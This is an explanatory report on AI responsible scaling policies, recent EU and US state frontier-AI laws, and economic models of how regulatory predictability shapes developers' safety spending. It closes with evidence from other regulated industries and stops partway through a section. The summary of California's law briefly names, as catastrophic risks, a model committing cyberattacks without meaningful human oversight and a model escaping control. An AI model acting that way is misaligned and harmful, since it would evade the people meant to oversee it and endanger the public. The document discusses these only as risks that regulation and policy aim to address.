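# Responsible scaling policies and the effect of predictable international regulation on AI developers

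## What responsible scaling policies are and what governments now expect

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a public document in which an AI company names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for, states what protections it must have before it releases a model with those abilities or trains a stronger one, and commits to a course of action if the protections are not ready. "Scaling" means making models more capable than any before them, mostly by training them with more computing power. These policies cover catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies address everyday harms, such as biased or false answers, in other documents.

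Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023 and still uses that name for its own. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, so the general term is safety framework. All three companies are frontier developers, which means they train the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have imposed legal duties that overlap with much of what these frameworks cover, and developers say they want predictable rules. Predictable rules may not make AI safer, because a weak rule can be as predictable as a strong one, and a company that knows exactly what it must do may do no more than that.

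### One model, from test to pause

Suppose a developer is training a fictional model called Heron. The steps in this example follow *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which gave the idea its general form. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote it under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

The developer's policy sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stated safeguards. In this example, Heron reaches the threshold if it could guide someone without expert training through the laboratory work of making a pandemic pathogen. That work takes expertise today, and the worry is that a model would supply that expertise to anyone who asked. Staff try to get Heron to do such tasks at set points during training and again before release. The tests have to give early warning because a model may cross the threshold between one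 test and the next.

If Heron does badly on the tests, training continues and the developer may release the model with its existing safeguards. METR saw this as a large part of the appeal. Someone who wants a moratorium on AI development and someone who thinks it is too early to worry can accept the same policy, because it halts development only where tests show danger. The argument depends on good tests, and METR admitted that the science of testing for catastrophic risk was very new and that tests might both miss dangers and raise constant false alarms.

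If Heron does well, the developer must have two safeguards in place. First, it must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with biological weapons, either by training the model to refuse or by monitoring use and stopping them. Second, its security must be strong enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run Heron without restrictions.

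The developer's next step depends on which safeguard is missing. If it cannot reliably restrict how Heron is used, it does not deploy the model, even inside the company. If its security is inadequate, withholding the model from customers is not enough, because someone could steal the weights. The developer then protects the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with this ability until its security is adequate. Once both safeguards are in place, the developer can deploy Heron, and medical researchers can use its knowledge of biology. Some abilities might require protections that nobody knows how to build. METR suggested that for a model that could automate AI research, a policy might commit the developer to a pause with no end date.

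A promise like this is an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has a given capability, given safeguards will be in place. METR's list of what a good policy contains covers the same steps (limits, protections, evaluation, response) and adds accountability, which is some way for outsiders to check that the developer kept its promise. Heron's case shows why accountability is needed, since the developer chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results.

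Another problem is that the developer commits to pausing Heron whatever its competitors do. If a less careful company carries on, the careful one loses its position and the world may be no safer. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all held back but each loses by holding back alone. METR proposed an escape clause that would let a developer continue scaling if it judges its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and has tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that what it is doing is no longer safe. The clause would make the developer disclose the danger but would not reduce it. METR looked to states to do that, because they could limit scaling for all developers at once.

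### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's policy came out a week before METR's description. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, in imitation of the biosafety levels that govern laboratories, and gave test results that would move a model to the third level. At that level Anthropic's security had to make theft of the weights unlikely for criminals and expensive even for states. Anthropic also had to define the fourth level, with tests for it, before it could train models beyond the third. The board could change the policy, as long as Anthropic published the change. (It has used that freedom, most extensively in a third version in February 2026.)

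In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. By March 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

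The people who promoted these policies did not think they were sufficient. METR wrote that "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future", in a paragraph it revised on 26 October 2023 after readers worried that it might suggest the opposite. Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credits with much of the idea, argued the same autumn that voluntary commitments would probably never be universal or well supervised, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would offer voluntarily. He guessed that a very good policy, properly carried out, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but said the remaining risk would still be large. He also expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier by giving lawmakers procedures already tried in practice. Some critics feared that lawmakers would copy these procedures and write the companies' own idea of safety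 into law.

Later events give both predictions some support. In the opening findings of California's statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature described published frameworks as an existing industry practice, said that not all developers reported enough, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The law did build on the industry's practice, but it also leaves each developer to write the framework it must obey.

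### What the laws and codes require

A regulatory expectation is anything a government or international body has told developers to do, whether in law, a code or guidance. As of early December 2026, these are the main ones for frontier developers.

The EU AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, with extra duties for models that carry "systemic risk". The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and that the European Commission can also designate a model. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers of such models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also notify the Commission and report incidents,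 according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance with those duties. Signatories agree to write and follow a safety framework for models with systemic risk. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Code has no penalties of its own, so any fines come from the Act.

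California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The statutory text that GovBuddy reproduces defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.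 The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's SB 53* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) describes how the legislature dropped requirements for developers to be able to shut models down, undergo yearly outside audits and report incidents within 72 hours. Some of these requirements may return, because in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on independent verification and "kill switches" (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The resulting proposals, which are not law, cover safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and state powers in an emergency (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 18 November 2026).

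New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate applies the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's law and requires nearly the same framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. They must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

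Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish and follow a framework and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the maximum penalties match New York's, but neither New York nor California requires such an audit. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

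The United States government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes two: a framework under which the government evaluates models for cybersecurity risks, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several bills in Congress would impose binding duties, but none has passed.

### Four kinds of regulatory uncertainty

A developer reading these texts in December 2026 may still be unsure whether a rule will come, what it will require, how an authority will apply it to a particular model, and whether rivals will face it too. Each uncertainty needs a different remedy. For example, better drafting can clarify what a rule requires, but it does not help a developer who suspects that Congress is about to override the rule.

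It is unclear whether a federal rule will come and, if it does, whether it will last. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces a year of attempts to displace state legislation, beginning with a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the areas the three state laws cover. Then the midterm elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the bill's Democratic author is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Developers cannot yet tell whether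 in 2028 they will have to undergo an audit under Illinois law, under federal law, or not at all.

New York is the clearest example of uncertainty about what a rule will require. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December, on the understanding that lawmakers would replace most of it, and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Her opening proposal was California's law almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, 2026). The replacement also dropped the June bill's ban on deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that spent the summer of 2025 preparing for the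 June bill was therefore preparing for a version that never took effect. The new office may still add reporting and publication requirements of its own.

Even when the text of a rule is settled, it remains unclear how an authority will apply it to a given model. Suppose Heron's developer releases it in California and then keeps improving it through further training. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves the developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what counts, and the attorney general may later disagree. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model could start below the threshold and cross it after release. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 1 January 2027, and the legislature told it to consider how early developers can know whether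 the law covers them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement the statute, lists choices California still faces, including which companies the policy should cover and how detailed a framework must be.

Whether rivals will face the same rule depends partly on enforcement. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which would include practically every major frontier developer in the world. But a foreign competitor that gives its model away for anyone to download may earn less than $500 million a year, in which case it needs no framework. If it earns more, a state attorney general would still have to collect a penalty from a company with no office or assets in the United States. A Californian developer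 deciding how long to hold Heron back would want to know whether the state could collect, which the statute does not settle.

### Four links between shared rules and safer AI

A predictable rule is one whose content, timing and application a developer can foresee. The argument that predictable international rules make AI safer has four steps: governments share expectations, this reduces developers' uncertainty, developers act differently as a result, and their new behavior is safer. Evidence for one step is easily mistaken for evidence for the whole argument. For example, matching wording in two statutes shows that legislators agreed, but not how developers responded. A developer that tightened its security after a law passed may have been responding to the law, to a theft, or to a customer.

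A shared standard requires governments to expect roughly the same things of developers. The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, which is encouraging, but similarly worded laws can still impose different duties, and all three states are in one country. The EU built its rules around a different concept, with a lower computing threshold.

Shared expectations reduce a developer's uncertainty only if they provide information the developer did not already have. An agreement among governments that developers should manage "severe risks" gives the people testing Heron very little new information. A shared rule that legislators reopen every year, or that an agency can extend as it sees fit, may leave a developer about as unsure as before, though perhaps about smaller things.

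There is a good argument that reducing uncertainty about regulation changes what developers do. Security strong enough to protect Heron's weights from a determined thief takes a long time to build, and a developer that knows in 2026 what regulators will demand in 2028 can start right away. Without that knowledge, it may prefer to wait because it could waste money on the wrong safeguard. But predictable rules may not change a developer's conduct if it already does what they require or finds the penalty too small to matter. For the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties, a single maximum fine is about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

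Finally, regulation can lead developers to act less safely. California penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. A developer can lower its risk of a penalty by keeping its promises or by promising less. The statute allows it to weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Either response to the rule would be predictable, but only keeping the promises would help if Heron turned out to be dangerous.

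## What economic models predict

Economists' standard explanation is that a company might put off a safeguard until it knows the rules because it cannot recover the money, does not yet know whether it will need the safeguard, and does not have to decide today. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out the general theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The company holds something like an option, and spending now uses it up. The safeguard therefore has to be worth more than its price by at least the option value of waiting, which is the value of being able to decide later with better information.

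This theory and the models of competing companies below mainly concern how less uncertainty might change what companies do. Each predicts what companies would do if certain assumptions held. None measures what any developer has done, so their usefulness depends mostly on whether the assumptions fit.

### When waiting pays

Suppose Heron's developer is considering a safeguard that costs c = $100 million, none of which it can recover. Lawmakers will decide in a year whether to require it. During that year the safeguard would be worth b = $40 million to the developer, perhaps because it reassures some corporate customers. After that it is worth nothing unless the law requires it. The developer thinks the probability of a rule is r. For simplicity, a dollar next year counts the same as a dollar now.

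Building now costs c − b, or $60 million, whether or not lawmakers pass a rule. Waiting costs $100 million if they do and nothing if they don't, so its expected cost is r × $100 million. The developer therefore builds now only if r is above 0.6.

If the rule is certain to come (r = 1), the developer has to buy the safeguard anyway, so it builds at once to gain the extra year's benefit. At r = 0.5, waiting costs $50 million on average and building costs $60 million, so the developer waits, and the public goes at least a year without protection. If it is certain that no rule is coming (r = 0), the developer never builds. A predictable absence of rules therefore leaves the public less protected than uncertainty does, because at r = 0.5 the safeguard still arrives half the time, a year late.

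If lawmakers announced their decision today instead of in a year, the public would be safer at r = 0.5 but less safe at r = 0.7. At r = 0.5, half the time the announcement is yes and the developer builds the safeguard a year earlier than it would have. The other half of the time it never builds the safeguard, which is what would have happened anyway. At r = 0.7, the developer was already going to build the safeguard now as a precaution. An early announcement leaves that unchanged seven times in ten, but the other three times the developer learns that it can drop the safeguard.

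Early news saves the developer an average of $20 million at r = 0.5 and $18 million at r = 0.7. A developer that asks for regulatory certainty may therefore be sincere, but its request is not evidence that certainty would make anyone safer.

The 0.6 comes from the invented figures. In general, the developer builds now if r is above 1 − b/c. This threshold is low for safeguards that mostly benefit the developer and high for those that mostly benefit other people. Protecting Heron's weights from thieves also protects a valuable commercial asset, so a developer might do much of that without a rule. A filter that stops Heron from helping with pathogens earns little from customers and may frustrate those who are biologists. With b near zero, the developer builds the filter early only if it is almost sure that a rule will require it, so uncertainty about regulation most discourages the safeguards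 that the market rewards least.

A developer that waited might also have to keep Heron off the market while it built the safeguard. If that cost another $50 million, waiting would cost r × $150 million and the bar would drop to 0.4. A long grace period between a law's passage and its enforcement would remove that cost and return the bar to 0.6. Grace periods help developers plan for a rule, but in this example they also make it easier to delay building the safeguard.

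The example only partly describes a frontier developer. Some of a developer's safety spending is hard to recover, such as spending on secure buildings and hardware designed around them. But it can move engineers, and what they have learned, to other work, so building early is less risky than in the example. A real developer can also lobby to reduce r, which the example treats as outside its control. A developer that expects to pay $100 million if a rule passes has a reason to spend money on that lobbying. Whether companies wait in practice is an empirical question, which economists have tested in other regulated industries.

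### A certain rule with unknown contents

Now suppose that lawmakers will certainly require a safeguard but have not said which design. Heron's developer can build one design today for $60 million, and q is the probability that lawmakers will require that design. If they require a different one, the developer has to spend another $100 million to build it. Building now therefore costs $60 million plus (1 − q) × $100 million on average, while waiting costs $100 million. Building now is cheaper only if q is above 0.6.

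With two equally likely designs, building early costs $110 million on average, and the developer waits even though it knows for certain that a rule is coming. If the regulator publishes the design, q rises to 1 and the developer builds the right safeguard immediately. Publishing the design cannot backfire as early news about the rule's existence could, because it cannot release the developer from the duty.

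A developer may be unsure both whether a rule will come and what it will require, as developers in New York were in the summer of 2025. It then builds early only if the probability of a rule (r) times the probability of having the right design (q) is above 0.6. With an 80% chance of a rule and a 70% chance of having the right design, the product is 56%, so the developer waits, although either chance would be enough if the other were certain.

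The same calculation gives an argument for shared international rules. If three governments are each certain to require a safeguard but choose its design independently, and a developer's early design has an 80% chance of satisfying each of them, the chance of satisfying all three is about 51%. Because failing in any one place means paying to rebuild, the developer waits. If the three agreed on one standard, the chance would be 80% and the developer would build now. However, governments do copy one another, as New York copied California, so a developer that had prepared for one state had better odds in the other than independence would suggest. A formal agreement adds less when lawmakers already copy one another.

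These calculations don't depend on whether the safeguard works. Suppose legislators replace a 70% chance of requiring the $100 million safeguard with a certain requirement for a $5 million document that protects nobody. Heron's developer would have built the safeguard today, but under the new rule it promptly writes the document and does nothing more. The rule is more predictable but less strict, and the public is worse off. Because predictability affects when a developer acts and strictness affects what it does, whether predictable rules improve safety also depends on how strict they are.

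### Suppliers and their customers

So far, Heron's developer has only had to consider lawmakers. Models from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can include other companies too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain in which one company makes a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it, say for hospitals. The regulator first sets a floor, or minimum level of safety, for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The general developer chooses how safe to make its model, and the specialist adds more safety or leaves it as it is. If either company walks away, both earn nothing. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

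The table gives a worked example of the game, using the paper's simplest values (all cost and revenue parameters equal 1) and an even split of revenue. The units are arbitrary.

| Rule | Safety from the general developer | Safety of the final product | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
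| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the general developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the product up to at least 0.38, the general developer contributes nothing, because the product will reach 0.38 anyway. The specialist supplies the full 0.38 and stops there, so the product ends up about a quarter less safe than with no rule, even though it was already above the floor. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split of revenue that leaves both companies a share, some floor has this effect. A much weaker floor, such as 0.3, changes nothing, because the general developer then earns more by contributing.

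Floors on both companies can do the opposite. In the last row, safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. The companies were free to choose those levels without a rule, but they could not trust each other to do so. Once the general developer has done its part, the specialist earns more by adding less than it promised, and the general developer knows this in advance. A rule that holds both to the bargain is a commitment device, which makes a promise believable by removing the option to break it. Both companies would pay to have such a rule, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms call for regulation.

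This result depends mostly on the assumptions that customers pay for safety and that a specialist can add whatever the general developer leaves out. Both are reasonable for a hospital chatbot that gets dosages wrong, but they fit catastrophic risk badly. A hospital software firm can do nothing about someone who steals Heron's weights, and few customers will pay extra because Heron refuses to help other people make pathogens. The European and American frontier rules also place their main duties on the developers of general models, which is not the arrangement predicted to backfire.

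The theorem about firms seeking regulation applies to a supplier and its customer, who share revenue and each gain when the other does more. It does not cover two frontier developers competing for the same customers.

Even within supply chains, the backfiring depends on details. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose customer-service chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then decide how much further training to do and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

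Each firm in this game has a target level of safety and adds to what the provider supplies until it reaches that target. A minimum standard below the target changes nothing. If the standard is higher, the firms top up to the standard, and the provider's own spending stays the same or rises, so minimum standards do not backfire. Tsoy attributes the earlier paper's different result to its stylised cost function and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of moves probably matters as well. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies split the revenue before anyone invests, so a general developer that skimps on safety keeps its share. In Tsoy's game, the fee is set after the provider invests, and a provider that skimps cannot charge as much because its customers have to spend more on safety. Selling access to a finished model at a set price more closely resembles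 Tsoy's game, while a long-term contract to share revenue from models not yet trained is closer to the earlier one.

The provider may still spend too little on safety training because it bears the full cost but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Together, the firms would pay more for a safer model, but each bargains separately, so the provider never receives that money. Tsoy suggests a subsidy as one way around this collective action problem. Moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider would not help, because the provider would raise its fees. Very strict floors may lead the firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market.

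Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Accidents in the model are common enough to follow a statistical curve, and companies spend on safety because those accidents cost them money. A disaster that has never happened has not cost them anything, so it does not give them the same reason to spend. The finding that minimum safety standards do not backfire is encouraging for the regulation of everyday errors, but it is little evidence of whether Heron's developer would secure the weights.

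### Rivals that might cheat

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition between two frontier developers. Each chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to top speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace, slower than a developer's top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time, and its likelihood usually rises, and never falls, as the developer gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Until then, each earns more as its own model improves and less as its rival's does.

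Two developers may both race, always going at top speed, or both pace themselves by keeping level with safety knowledge. An outcome is stable if neither developer gains by departing from it, and which outcomes are stable depends on how dangerous racing is. The thresholds for this danger are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of top speed, α is how quickly a developer's own progress raises its profits, and β is how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower threshold, lasting restraint is not stable. Between the thresholds, racing and pacing are both stable. Above the upper threshold, pacing is stable and racing is not, because a developer in the lead gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down.

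In one of the paper's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. The boundaries are then disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advanced at nine tenths of top speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger because holding back then reduces growth by less.

The middle range matters most for regulation. Both developers would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. In the paper's example, a leader that slows down to let its rival catch up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep it racing. If each developer expected the other to pace, neither would want to break away. A shared rule could create that expectation, perhaps without heavy fines. Of the arguments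 in these models for predictable international rules, this one applies most directly to frontier developers. The rules would help by removing doubt about whether rivals will face them too.

That argument assumes each developer can see what the other is doing. In practice, a company's best models are often internal, and outsiders know little about them until release. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag before a developer can see its rival's progress. During the lag, a developer that cheats can race unseen and build a lead that its rival cannot close. A longer lag allows a larger lead, and past a certain length restraint breaks down. With the illustrative values above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, the longest lag at which restraint holds is about 0.61 units of the model's time. At a disaster rate of 0.7 it is about 0.20, so restraint requires much faster detection when the disaster rate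 is lower.

The lag matters only in the middle range of danger. When danger is lower, developers show no restraint however closely they are monitored, and when it is higher, they show restraint however long the lag is. Within the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh point out that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company. A report due when a model is released, like California's transparency report, comes too late to shorten the lag.

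However, more openness does not always help. The companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that stopping is permanent and that each developer suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable. Somewhat better monitoring can then make immediate stopping unstable, because a developer that will find out fairly soon that its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. In this model, a disclosure rule that made developers moderately well informed about each other could therefore be worse than one that left them uninformed.

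Both models depend on the assumptions that a disaster would ruin both companies and that both know how likely it is. The first assumption fits a loss of control over AI that leaves no market to compete in. It fits a terrorist attack with Heron's help much less well, since such an attack could kill thousands of people and leave Heron's rivals in business. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also counted the harm to everyone else, but they assume that companies count only lost profits. The second assumption is hard to meet because developers and their critics disagree widely about the danger. A rival that believes the danger is low will race even if Heron's developer believes it is high, and monitoring will only confirm that the rival is racing. Better tests for dangerous abilities could narrow that disagreement, which in this setting would help more than a more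 predictable fine.

### Rules a regulator will still want to keep

Developers also have to judge whether a regulator will keep its rules. Suppose a regulator announces that it will ban Heron's successor if it proves dangerous. By the time the regulator finds out, hospitals and banks may depend on the model, and a ban would do far more harm than the regulator expected when it made the threat. A developer that foresees this will not take the threat seriously. Economists call a rule time-consistent if the regulator would still choose to keep it at every later date. Developers will assign an r below 1 to a rule that lacks this property, however firmly the regulator announces it.

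*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for rules that pass this test. In its model, one regulator oversees one company, which decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Some dangers show up only as the technology is scaled up, others only as time passes. At every point, the company learns at least as much as the regulator and is at least as keen to scale up, because it takes more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator does not know exactly what the company knows or wants. It can use taxes, caps or any mixture of them, and looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

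Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps scaling in each period at the level it would choose itself, given what it has learned so far. The company can choose any level up to the cap. Letting it go slower makes sense because a company eager to scale slows down only for a good reason, such as bad news the regulator has not heard or the value of waiting until more is known. Waiting benefits the public here because it delays the danger rather than a safeguard against it.

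Other rules do as well as the adaptive cap in the worst case, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that only the adaptive cap is also time-consistent when the technology has finitely many levels. The others can fail in three ways. A company that expects the regulator to back down may speed up or stop to influence the next version of the rule. The regulator may learn enough to rule out the cases that justified a harsh provision, and then see no reason to keep it. Or the technology may reach a level at which the regulator no longer wants to carry out its plan.

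A developer can learn how the regulator will set the cap, but not where the cap will be in two years, because that depends on evidence nobody has yet. If Heron's developer has to build a safeguard for a particular level of capability, it may still decide to wait. A fixed cap would be easier to plan for, but the developer would have less reason to expect it to last. Some of the regulatory uncertainty that developers complain about may be unavoidable in any rule that is revised as new evidence comes in, though an agency can still publish its method for revising the rule. California's yearly review of its definitions provides much less than that.

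The proof assumes a regulator that can see how far the company has scaled and can stop it from scaling further. Regulators can roughly measure the computing power used in a training run, but that is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. A cap that nobody can exceed is also a much stronger restraint than California's fines. The assumption that technology cannot go backwards is a better fit for AI models whose weights anyone can download than for those their developer can switch off. More importantly for international rules, the economic model includes only one country. A regulator whose own companies are falling behind foreign rivals has a reason unrelated to safety to raise the cap, so a cap that is time-consistent with one regulator may not be with several.

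Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the foreign rival as a time limit. The regulator wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will never exceed a certain level and that development will never fall more than twelve months behind its full-speed schedule, since by then a rival might catch up. It has to commit to its rules before it knows how much protection a month of safety research will provide.

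In Gan's scenario, the final and most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without further safety work. If safety research is as productive as expected, putting all computing power into it would bring the model under the ceiling in about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends this to 30 months, so the regulator can hope to keep both promises. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as expected, no policy can keep both. These figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way.

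The comparison between types of rule does not depend on the exact figures. A ceiling on risk fixes the level of danger, but the delay varies because development has to slow down whenever safety research progresses more slowly than hoped. A rule about computing power, such as a minimum share for safety research, fixes the release dates instead, so Heron's developer would find it much easier to plan around. However, neither the developer nor the regulator would know in advance how dangerous Heron would be at release.

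## What studies of other regulated industries found

About a dozen companies develop frontier AI, and the laws that cover them have applied for less than a year and a half. That is too few companies and too short a period to show statistically how companies respond to uncertain rules. There are many more medical device makers, power companies and chemical manufacturers, and economists can compare some that faced a rule with others that did not.

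### Guidance for makers of medical devices

Companies must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a high-risk medical device, such as an artificial heart valve, in the United States. The first company with a new kind of device may not know what evidence the FDA will want, and the FDA may not know either. Later companies with similar devices can see what the FDA accepted.

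*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that pioneers of new high-risk medical devices spent 34% longer in the approval process than followers, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs upwards of 7% of what it takes to bring such a device to market. Earlier research on drugs had found that pioneers had the advantage. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern's explanation is that drugs are fairly alike and the FDA has regulated them for decades, while devices vary much more.

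Pioneers might wait longer for approval because of uncertainty about how their product works in the body or about which trials and documents the regulator expects. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a later paper on medical software, describes Stern's distinction between these two kinds, technological uncertainty and uncertainty about the application. Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was.

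Written guidance made more difference. In an early version of the study, Stern (2014) found that approvals took about 40% less time once the FDA had published formal guidance. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports her finding that approval came 6.1 months faster for nine devices with guidance. Device makers already knew they would need approval, so the guidance could only have reduced their uncertainty about what the FDA wanted. The study is therefore unusually good evidence for the earlier prediction that publishing a rule's contents helps even when everyone knows the rule is coming.

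The FDA chooses when to publish guidance, however, and it may do so once its reviewers know a type of device well. Their experience might have sped up later approvals even without the guidance. The data also leave out companies that gave up or that the FDA turned down, because they come from the agency's database of approvals, as Stern (2013) explained in an online discussion of her project. Another participant asked whether faster review should be a goal at all, given how many products had turned out to be unsafe. Stern makes no judgment in her study about trading safety for speed.

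The study contains some evidence about companies' choices. Those with less money were less often pioneers, which is consistent with a long and unpredictable review being harder on companies that cannot afford to wait. If that is the reason, clearer guidance would bring more small companies into new markets, which is good for competition but does not by itself make any device safer.

A lighter rule can have similar effects to a clearer one. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers linked FDA records to patents and health insurance claims to study the effects of deregulating certain medical devices. More companies entered, the number and quality of new technologies rose, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced companies. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more legal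 liability. Rogers' explanation is that standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review before sale.

When companies do more after a regulator clarifies a rule, the regulator may also have reduced its requirements, which could explain the change. Rogers' result is also a poor guide to relaxing rules for a product whose risks are not yet understood, because an agency is most likely to deregulate devices whose risks it already knows.

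### Whether companies trust a policy to last

A wind farm takes years to pay for itself, so an investor has to guess whether current policy will last that long. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) studied American states that required utilities to get a share of their electricity from renewable sources. Some of these states had earlier passed and then repealed laws restructuring their electricity markets. Investors there had a recent reason to doubt that the renewable requirement would last, even though it was as legally binding as in the other states.

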